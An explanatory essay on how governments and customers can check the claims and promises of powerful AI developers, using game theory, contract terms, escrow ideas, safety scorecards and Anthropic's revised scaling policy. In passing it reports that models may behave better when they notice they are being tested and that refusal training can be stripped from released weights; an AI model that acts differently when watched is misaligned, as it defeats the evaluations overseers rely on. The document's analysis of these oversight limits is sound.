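# How a weaker party can verify the promises of a far more powerful AI developer

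## What do AI developers promise, and why is it hard to check?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. They publish test results for their models, pledge to watch for dangerous behaviour, and offer benefits such as near-free access, training for civil servants or help with a country's health goals. Governments, businesses and private citizens increasingly have to decide how far to trust these claims and promises. The developer is the stronger party because it knows more about its systems, has more money and technical staff, and has more freedom to act. The weaker party is whoever must decide whether to rely on the developer's statements, which can be a hospital, a small country, the public at large or, occasionally, a department of the United States government.

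### Three kinds of statement

"This model passed our tests" is a claim about a present fact, which someone with access to the records could check the same day. "We will not deploy without safeguards" is a promise about future conduct, which no one can examine yet. The only evidence is how the company has behaved before and what it would gain or lose by breaking its word. "You will share in the gains" is an offer of future benefit. Judging it takes the same evidence about the company, plus evidence about who will count the gains and whether there will be any, since even a developer acting in good faith could end up with nothing to share.

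On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document listing voluntary steps. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Nobody could have checked these promises at the signing because they were about future conduct. Developers do often publish test results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR notes that details of how they reached the results can be scant.

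The promise "this model is safe" is phrased as a present fact, but it is mostly a forecast of how the model will behave with users and tasks that no tester has tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results reveal much about behavior outside the test setting. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Testing is still useful, since Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. But even if a company can prove that its model passed the tests, it may be wrong that the model is safe.

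### The health ministry's offer

Suppose a leading AI developer offers to let a small country's health ministry use its best model in the ministry's clinics for a nominal price. The company says the model is safe. It also promises not to train on patient data and to give the ministry a share of the revenue if the work leads to discoveries.

While the first contract runs, the ministry can confirm that access is cheap by reading the price on the invoice. After that, cheap access is only a promise. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced that Anthropic would supply its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. That offer was followed by a 40% discount on usage-based prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The analyst firm Gartner warns that buyers find usage-based bills difficult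 to predict.

The assurance contains a claim about the model and a promise about the company's conduct. The claim that the model is safe concerns the present, but it also includes the forecast already described. The company also promises not to train on patient data, and it has to keep that promise every day the system runs. If it stopped, nothing would look different in the clinics. Developers already make this promise to health services. OpenAI has told American hospitals that it won't use content from its healthcare chatbot for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals*.

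Small differences in wording can change what a promise covers. In an older version of its commercial terms, Anthropic promised not to train on customer content "from paid Services". A ministry using donated credits would want to know whether the services it used counted as paid.

The revenue share offers only future benefits, and it is hard even to state precisely. Suppose the ministry's doctors spend a year using the model on a disease, and then a laboratory abroad uses the same model to find a drug for it. Someone has to decide whether the discovery "resulted" from the ministry's work.

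The closest real parallel to the whole arrangement is the three-year memorandum that Rwanda's government signed with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic agreed to support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths, and to provide credits for using its models. The announcement contains no terms for health data, no measure by which either side could later judge success and, unlike the hypothetical case, no mention of shared revenue. The memorandum itself may well contain more detail.

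### Four gaps, and the remedies they defeat

Buyers in ordinary markets can protect themselves by inspecting the goods, getting a second opinion, suing, or buying elsewhere. The ministry could try all of these, but it would run into a different difficulty with each.

Inspection fails because the ministry lacks information about what happens on computers that the developer owns, in buildings the developer controls. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) points out that an overseer can often get detailed information only with the cooperation of the party it oversees. An inspector in that position sees what the developer chooses to show. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that developers generally give even professional evaluators only "black box" access, which means that they can put questions to a model and read its answers but cannot examine its training data, its algorithms or its weights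 (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). An ordinary customer cannot be certain which model is answering, or that nobody is copying the data.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares the problem to hiring, where a candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and that gap can persist after the work is done. Similarly, the ministry would sign without knowing how well the model suits its clinics, and a year later it might still not know what had happened to its records.

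Even if the developer disclosed everything, the ministry might have nobody able to interpret the many test scores, which is a gap in **expertise**. The ministry could seek a second opinion. In medicine this works because the other doctor has comparable training, can examine the same patient and can order well-understood tests. AI evaluation has no such settled practice. Anka Reuel, who researches it at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy falls as the systems become more complex. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, while an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the standard SecureBio reports against. A second opinion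 is still worth having, but the ministry would struggle to judge how thorough it was.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed those rushed schedules to the companies having "all the bargaining power". Bargaining power also determines what a customer can recover in court. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contracts with Anthropic, PBC, the American company. In the copy of the terms on ConductAtlas, the liability clause rules out compensation for lost data, lost revenue or savings that failed to appear, and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A ministry that paid $1 for the year could therefore recover at most $1 if it sued and won.

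That clause has exceptions, and a ministry's lawyers should find out whether misuse of patient records falls under one of them. The cap protects both sides, so it is not evidence of bad faith. But a small customer may have to accept the standard terms unchanged, while a large one can get better terms. OpenAI has agreed terms with the US government that run for 27 months, to the end of 2028. American hospitals have another advantage, because a federal privacy law backs OpenAI's promises to them with fines that can reach millions of dollars. The ministry's country may have a privacy law as well, but it would be harder to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there.

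The remaining option is to change supplier, which depends on the **ability to walk away**. The US health department gave its staff Claude in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, with the offer about to expire, it announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, read this as an apparent admission of dependence. The department called the contract a six-month bridge to a longer-term arrangement.

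There is also evidence that the department could stop using Claude. Earlier in 2026 it had switched Claude off under a government-wide ban, and it was "able to muddle through", presumably with other models, as the contracts lawyer David Timm says in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. Still, it seems to have found staying easier, even with several rival suppliers available. A small ministry that had rebuilt its clinics' paperwork around one model would probably find leaving harder, and the developer would know that when negotiating the renewal price.

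### Verifying, trusting and enforcing

The ministry could do three things about the data promise, and they are easy to confuse. It could try to verify a claim by gathering evidence that it is true, such as records showing where patient files went. It could trust the company, expecting it to behave well where there is no such evidence. Or it could arrange to enforce the promise, so that a breach brings a penalty for the company or redress for the ministry. Succeeding at one does not ensure the others. The ministry might prove that the company had trained on its files but have no remedy, or have an excellent contract but never learn that the company had broken it.

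*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws a related distinction between two problems. The paper is about how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI against them, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. In the first problem, one side only lacks information about the other's motives and capabilities, so complete information would solve it. In the second, the promiser stands to gain by breaking the promise. Information alone cannot solve this, so someone has to change the promiser's incentives or remove the option to break the promise. The paper notes that the two problems overlap in practice, because a signal that informs an audience often also puts the sender's reputation at stake.

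The party making a promise usually knows how tempted it is to break it, and the party receiving the promise does not. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models a party that offers a contract and may renege if its alternative is attractive enough, where only that party knows how attractive the alternative is. In the model's outcome, every such party, however dependable, behaves and earns as if everyone knew it to be the least able to commit. A developer therefore gets no credit for scruples that others cannot see, and the only measures that help beforehand are those that improve the worst case.

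This result depends on a particular assumption about what people infer from an unexpected offer, and Li applies it to credit ratings, not to AI. It still suggests a good question for the ministry: what would the least scrupulous company that could have made the same offer do next, and what would stop it?

### Credible commitments, cheap talk and costly signals

A commitment is a pledge to do something or not to do it. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when the other side believes that the promiser will uphold it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it in much the same way and gives the example of an AI system committed to erasing any private information it receives. This definition is too weak for a ministry, because the ministry's belief could be wrong. Game theorists also require that keeping the promise be the rational choice for the promiser when it is tempted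 to break it. For the ministry, a credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep when the time comes.

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer choosing between a demanding and an undemanding job for Sally, who alone knows her ability. Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job if she is able, 1 from the undemanding job if she is less able, and 0 from a mismatch. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. If the demanding job is instead worth 2 to her whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing. In intermediate cases, where the speaker would like to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can still convey some information.

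A developer that warns the ministry not to use its model to read X-rays is like Sally in the first version, since a false warning would only lose it business. A developer that says "Our model is safe" is closer to Sally in the second version, because it would want the ministry to believe this just as much if the model were unsafe, at least until something went wrong in a clinic. Such a failure would embarrass the developer, which gives the two sides some common interest and makes the statement weak evidence of safety.

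Promises of future benefit are open to the same doubt, and eBay provides some evidence of how such promises work in a real market. In 2005 and 2006, eBay sellers who promised charitable donations that buyers could not verify had lower quality ratings than sellers whose donations buyers could verify, according to *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019). Their listings were less likely to sell, but those that did sell fetched higher prices, so some buyers paid extra for unverifiable promises. Online auctions differ greatly from national health systems, and the comparison does not show that any particular unverifiable promise was false.

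A costly signal is an act that an unreliable party would find too costly to imitate. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a resolved person shows resolve by doing something whose cost would probably deter an unresolved one. The developer in the ministry's case might pay for examiners chosen by the ministry to spend two months with the model before any clinic adopted it. A company that knew its model was unsafe would hesitate to do the same. But the signal would be about the company as it is now, and its strength and leadership may both have changed by the time it has to keep its promise.

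## When does a stronger party have reason to keep its word?

A developer that hopes to keep working with the ministry has something to lose by breaking its promise about patient data. Game theorists use a repeated game to compare that loss with the gain from a breach. Suppose the relationship brings the developer a benefit v in every year that it keeps its word. If it breaks its word, it makes a one-time gain g on top of that year's benefit, but the ministry finds out and never deals with it again. The developer also values later money less, so a dollar next year is worth δ (delta) dollars to it today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

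By breaking its word the developer gives up δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on. The whole series adds up to δv/(1 − δ), so the developer has reason to keep its promise as long as

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

If v is $10 million a year and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is $90 million. A breach that would bring in $50 million would therefore lose the developer more than it gained, so it has reason to keep its promise.

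The developer would lose the $90 million only if the ministry found out. If the ministry had an even chance of finding out, the developer would expect to lose $45 million, and a gain of $50 million would be worth the risk. This matters a great deal for the promise about patient data, because the clinics would see no change if the developer broke it. The ministry should also ask where the $10 million a year comes from. The ministry pays only a nominal price, so the money would have to come from later contracts at full price, or from other health services that are watching this one. If the developer expects neither, it has little to lose by breaking its word.

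### A temptation that grows

The gain from a breach may rise above $50 million. Suppose better models make patient records more valuable, and the gain grows by half each year. It reaches $75 million after one year and $112.5 million after two. The ceiling is still $90 million, so the promise fails in the second year.

If the ministry doesn't see this coming, the developer has good reason to keep its word at first. Breaking it after one year would bring $75 million. Waiting until the second year would bring $10 million of ordinary benefit plus a gain of $112.5 million, and that total, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for the year's delay, is worth about $110 million. (If the gain kept growing at that rate, the developer would do better still by waiting longer.) The ministry could therefore infer very little about the second year from the developer's good behavior in the first. Monteiro and Debs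 (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note a similar implication of the standard models of war: a rising state has an interest in keeping the peace while its power grows. They also point to weak but rising states that went to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

If the ministry does see it coming, the promise can fail much sooner. The ministry will refuse to renew for the second year. The developer then has no future business to protect in the first year, so it might as well take the $75 million. The ministry can predict this too, so it won't renew for the first year either. The same reasoning applies on the day of signing, when the developer again has no future business to protect and even $50 million is enough reason to break its promise. The promise therefore fails at once, even though it seemed to have $40 million to spare and nobody's motives have changed.

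In this argument, the promise fails mostly because both sides are certain of the date. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the developer outgrows the relationship, and that the ministry would notice and leave. The developer would then multiply each future year's benefit by 0.95 as well as by 0.9, which lowers the ceiling to about $59 million, so a $50 million breach still wouldn't be worthwhile. With a 10% chance each year, the ceiling drops to about $43 million and the same breach becomes worthwhile.

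### Power shift

A promise has to suit the incentives that the stronger party will have once its power has grown, and those may be very different from its incentives today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The idea comes from research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes two states that understand each other's motives perfectly. State A's chance of winning a war is about to rise. It would like to promise state B that it won't take advantage, but B knows that once A is stronger, it will demand the most that B would concede rather than fight. The most A can do is offer B everything in dispute now. If B's coming decline is steep enough compared with the cost of a war, even that won't make up for what B will lose later, so B does better to fight while it still can. B fears the terms it will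 have to accept in peacetime rather than an attack by A, much as a ministry fears the price at renewal.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In a simple version, war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are dividing, and the rising side's chance of victory goes up by Δ. If both sides are patient, they end up fighting when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the value, they fight when the rising side's chance of victory goes up by more than 25 percentage points.

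Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and civil wars, and also where no armies are involved, in studies of politicians who entrench a policy so that their successors can't undo it. In each case the parties cannot commit to what they will do later, and each can secure a share for itself now, at some loss. The ministry cannot attack a developer, but it can turn down the offer, and its government can pass a law while the developer still wants access to the country. Both options involve losses, and both may be worth more today than in three years.

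One difference favours the ministry. Fearon's states have no authority above them to enforce a deal, while a developer answers to courts in its own country. A small foreign customer may still get little from those courts.

The speed of the shift also matters. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that adds to military strength. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, because the weaker one gives ground a little at a time. They may fight if one small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would tip the balance sharply. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands because, Fearon explains, the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

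Breaking a deal into steps is of little help to the weaker party if one of the steps gives away all its leverage. A health ministry should look for such a step before it signs a deal with an AI developer. It might be handing over the full archive of patient records, or having clinics abandon their old paperwork.

The stronger side can also give up some of its power. In Fearon's model, the rising state may want to do this because it makes an attack less likely. Medieval rulers seem to have done something similar for foreign traders. According to adambrown.info's summary of Greif, Milgrom and Weingast's work on merchant guilds, rulers had reason to encourage strong guilds because a guild made the rulers' promises of protection believable, and trade grew after guilds formed. A developer could similarly help the ministry keep a rival's system in working order. The ministry could then leave the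 developer more easily, so a company that planned to exploit the ministry would be reluctant to help.

### Type shift

The arguments so far treat the developer's character as fixed. In signalling theory, a party's "type" is the set of its characteristics that others cannot observe, such as how willing it would be to exploit an advantage. Patell and Guest point out that types never change in the standard models. But leaders leave, and those who stay can come to want different things, so a promise that would bind the present leadership may not bind a later one.

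They calculate how much of this risk the weaker side can accept. Let c be what the weaker side would lose by acting now to protect itself, V what it would lose if exploited later, and p the probability that a restrained partner turns aggressive in between. The weaker side should hold off only if pV is no more than c, that is, if p is at most c/V. Suppose the ministry would lose 5 units by turning down the developer's offer and 100 if it were betrayed. It should accept only if the chance of the developer changing for the worse is 5% or less. That standard is hard to meet for a company that could change its chief executive or owner during the contract.

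Power shift and type shift can reinforce each other, since a rival may suspect that leaders will grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held the kind of power that Patell and Guest have in mind, so past behaviour can't settle whether leaders would change in this way. Their modest suggestions are to appoint people with a history of restraint and to keep talking, so that each round of diplomacy provides fresh evidence of what the current leaders want. Regular meetings with a developer could give a ministry the same kind of evidence about the company's leaders. A company can also put its promises in contracts, which, unlike a head of state's assurances, normally stay in force when the leadership changes.

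### Which costs change the choice

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about states. In its central case, AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. Its rivals might start a war to prevent this. The stakes in the ministry's dealings with a developer are far lower. But the paper's account of what makes a promise believable is based on gains and losses, and each part of that reasoning can be checked to see whether it also applies to a company.

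Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. They differ in when the promiser pays and whether its later conduct changes the amount. In the second year of the example, the developer would gain $112.5 million from a breach and lose $90 million in future business, leaving it $22.5 million better off. The table adds a cost of $30 million in each of the four forms. Results are in millions of dollars, valued as of that year, and are compared with keeping the promise at no extra cost.

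| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Keeps its word | Breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | +22.5 |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | −30 | −7.5 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | −30 | −7.5 |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 0 | −7.5 |
| Reducible cost | At the start, with a refund if it keeps its word | 0 | −7.5 |

A developer that has paid a sunk cost is poorer, but it is still $22.5 million better off breaking its word than keeping it. Installment costs have the same effect. An army base abroad involves both kinds of cost, because a state pays to build it and then pays for its upkeep every year.

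Such spending could still show that a party is trustworthy if no untrustworthy party would be willing to do it. Patell and Guest show that this condition fails in the states' case. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30, and an aggressive American government expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 130, because peace also preserves its chance to dominate later. It can therefore match whatever a restrained government would spend to show goodwill.

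A developer that keeps its word expects to earn $100 million from the ministry over time, counting the current year. One that plans to cheat immediately and leave the market gets $10 million plus the gain from the breach. If that gain is $50 million, the cheat gets only $60 million and the honest developer can outspend it, so an expensive local office is some evidence of good intentions. If the gain is $112.5 million, the cheat gets $122.5 million and can outspend the honest developer, so the office is no longer evidence of good intentions.

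Tying hands instead means making one of your own options unattractive. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can see that he won't pay it. A developer would use the same method to reassure a customer rather than to get a better price.

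If a penalty of this kind is large enough, the weaker party doesn't need to know whether the stronger party has scruples. In Patell and Guest's model, restrained and aggressive governments behave alike when the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, so the other side never learns which it is facing. A high enough penalty would likewise let the ministry stop worrying about the developer's scruples.

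It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. Governments usually commit themselves by making a promise publicly, so that they would lose support at home and abroad if they broke it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival state, especially if the United States came out ahead. Other countries could punish the United States only if it still needed them, and a state with overwhelming power might not.

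Customers are probably a more reliable audience than voters, because a hospital that hears of misuse in another country has its own records to worry about. But Schelling notes that a party can stake its reputation only if both its original position and the outcome are public, so a secret breach of the promise about patient data would not damage the developer's reputation. A contract that limits damages to the $1 fee also does almost nothing to bind the developer.

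### Hostages and escrow

A reducible cost is one that the promiser pays in advance and can partly recover through its later conduct. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters spends money now and recovers some of it if it goes to war, because it suffers fewer losses. Building shelters therefore signals a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the arrangement so that a state can signal restraint by spending money that it recovers if it leaves others alone.

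Economists have long used the term "hostage" for a deposit that backs a promise. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) associates credible commitments with irreversible, specialised investments and with acts by both sides to protect the relationship. Parisi (2017) explains that a hostage can protect the weaker party to a contract from opportunism by the stronger one. The hostage has to be something the promiser values.

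Anything a developer puts up as security for its promise should ideally be worth much less to the holder than to the developer, so that the holder gains little by seizing it. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* models governments whose decision to seize a company's assets depends partly on how well they could run those assets themselves. A developer that put a data centre in the weaker party's country would have reason to worry that the government there could seize it and run it. It might prefer to offer chips that are useless without its own software, because the government could destroy them but not profit from them.

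In an escrow, an independent third party holds the hostage. Patell and Guest class their version as speculative, and they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept anything like it today. They see three problems with it.

The parties have to decide when the deposit goes back. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then to break its word. One solution is to deposit something the owner can keep using. The United States could keep many AI chips in another jurisdiction and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This could also work for a company. Another solution is to hold the deposit until some time after AI reaches an agreed level, which would give the weaker side a safe period to catch up or negotiate.

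The parties also have to agree on the size of the deposit. In the ministry's example, a deposit of $22.5 million would just close the gap in the second year. If the gain grew by 50% the next year, the deposit would have to be almost $79 million. If the developer no longer cared about the ministry's business at all, the deposit would have to cover the entire gain. A sum that seems enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, so Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or even using historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. A company's gain from a single breach of a data promise is probably much smaller than a superpower's gain from dominance, so a deposit could plausibly cover it.

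Finally, a state strong enough to crush its rivals might also be able to take its deposit back by force. A developer can't do that to a bank, at least for now, so the ministry has more reason to worry about renegotiation. Schelling observes that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Here the ministry itself might agree to release the deposit if the developer made that a condition of renewal and the clinics could no longer work without the model. Schelling's remedy is a third party that is hard to reach, or one whose business depends on never renegotiating.

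Renegotiation is also harder if the penalty takes effect automatically. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned a set time after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They also consider systems that would lock or destroy a state's own assets if it struck first. Such triggers reduce the risk that a party will lose its nerve and fail to impose the penalty, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

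A deposit makes a breach more expensive, but it may be cheaper to make the breach less rewarding. *Denying Temptation to Grab*, which is about governments that seize companies' projects, cites a result by Engel and Fischer (2010) that a contractual cap on a company's profits can protect the company, because there is less to seize when business is good. The ministry could likewise reduce what the developer would gain from misusing its records by sending only the few details that each task requires. This would lower g in the formula rather than raise v.

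### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest call an action that would make breaking a promise extremely difficult or impossible a "foreclosure guarantee". For instance, the United States might build only AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that would refuse to do so for anyone. If rivals could be sure of this, they would not be troubled by the US government becoming stronger or more aggressive, since it still could not use these systems to design such weapons.

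No one can currently provide such a guarantee. Developers do not know how to make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo the training that taught it to refuse. Rivals would need to confirm that every known system complied and that no secret ones existed. Even a compliant system might help invent a technology that would be dangerous without the system's further help, or help build a successor with no restrictions. It might be possible to require each generation to pass its restrictions on to the next, but this would make mistakes in the restrictions very hard to correct.

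Breaking a promise is easier to rule out in advance when the promise is narrow. Patell and Guest discuss weapons with built-in limits on their use, and contrast a rule against striking first with a rule against entering a certain area. A weapon can obey the area rule using only its location, but to obey the first-strike rule it has to determine whether an attack has begun, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it.

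The promise not to train on patient data is narrow in this way. If the ministry ran a model on its own computers, with no connection to the developer, the records would never reach the company, so it could not train on them. The ministry would only have to inspect its own network rather than the developer's. It would probably have to accept a less capable model, because leading developers rarely hand over the weights of their best ones. The arrangement also would not make the model safe or settle next year's price. The claim "this model is safe" is more like the rule against striking first, since it requires a judgement about situations that nobody can list in advance.

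### Certain and uncertain power

In the worst case Patell and Guest consider, rivals are confident that the United States will gain overwhelming power and will want to use it against them. A credible promise of restraint is then very hard to make, though it might be possible with a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. In the case they consider realistic, rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up. Then a promise need only hold for a while, and several weak measures together may be reassuring enough to prevent a war.

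The ministry can tolerate a higher chance of abuse if it doubts that the developer will outgrow all restraints. In the earlier figures, refusal meant a loss of 5 and betrayal a loss of 100. If the ministry were sure the developer would outgrow all restraints, it could tolerate at most a 5% chance that the developer would then abuse its position. If the developer had only a one-in-five chance of becoming that powerful, the ministry could tolerate up to a 25% chance of abuse in that event.

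The two cases differ in what counts as success, though. Patell and Guest want to prevent a war, and a rival that feels safe enough will not start one, even if it is mistaken about American intentions. But if the ministry is wrong to feel safe, it loses its patients' data. It can reasonably accept more risk today because it doubts the developer will ever become so powerful, but those doubts won't restrain a developer that does. The ministry has to arrange the deposit, or the alternative supplier, while the developer still wants something from it.

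## What does a developer's track record show?

Before the ministry asks for a deposit or looks for a second supplier, it can check how well the developer has kept its earlier promises. This takes little effort because several groups already track this.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had published about their conduct by the end of 2024.

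The commitments were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers used their wording to divide them into 30 narrower indicators. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 if its own documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

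The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for eleven of the 16. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores of the individual companies.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require a company to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero for it. Some secrecy about security is sensible, because fully describing how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to pass each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

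High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and similar labels on AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and many of those passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether it changed their conduct.

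A later scorecard, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025), graded companies' written policies for managing severe risks. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 51%, almost three times the median. The scores measure the quality of the promises, so a company could score well and then ignore its policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, including safety incidents and military work. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Openness still affects the grade, since companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google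 DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their systems approached dangerous limits. The ministry would probably learn more from this finding than from the grades.

### How much a kept promise is worth

Suppose the ministry starts at even odds. It thinks the developer is as likely to be reliable, meaning that it always keeps its word, as to be an opportunist that keeps its word only when this suits it. A kept promise is evidence of reliability only to the extent that an opportunist might have broken it. If an opportunist keeps a share k of its promises of some kind, then after n kept promises in a row Bayes' rule puts the probability that the developer is reliable at

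1/(1 + kⁿ).

An opportunist might keep 95% of its easy promises, such as publishing test results with each new model, because they are good marketing. Ten kept promises of this kind would raise the probability that a developer isn't an opportunist only from 50% to about 63%. An opportunist might keep just 30% of its hard promises, such as holding back a finished model that turns out to be unsafe. One kept promise of that kind would raise the probability from 50% to about 77%, as much as 24 easy ones would. Keeping a promise that every company would keep anyway provides no evidence.

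These percentages are only illustrations. The formula also treats each promise as a separate test, which is often wrong. If the developer kept ten promises because one large customer insisted on all of them, the ministry has learned little more than it would have from one kept promise.

The ministry usually learns more from a broken promise than from a kept one. Careful companies also make mistakes, so the definition above is too harsh in treating a single breach as proof that a developer is not reliable. Suppose instead that a reliable developer accidentally breaks 1% of the promises that are easy to keep, and an opportunist breaks 5%. After ten such promises kept and one broken, the probability that the developer is reliable is about 23%.

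The ministry would have to judge which breaches to count. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its deadline. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. Few people would hold the three-day delay against the company, but the longer interval made the promise easier to keep.

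### Changing a promise before it binds

Stopping work on a dangerous model is one of the biggest sacrifices a developer can promise. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments required Anthropic to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of ability, and to pause development if it couldn't do so in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

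On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not established that the risk was high. Its other reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need.

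Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund mention another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

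Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

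There is also evidence in Anthropic's favour. When it launched the previous model, it promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by more capable models, and it published the one on Opus 4.6 two weeks before the policy rewrite. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards that the old policy called for, and version 3.0 kept them. That same month, though, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the risks in question did not require protection against them.

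The pledge to pause had always been conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

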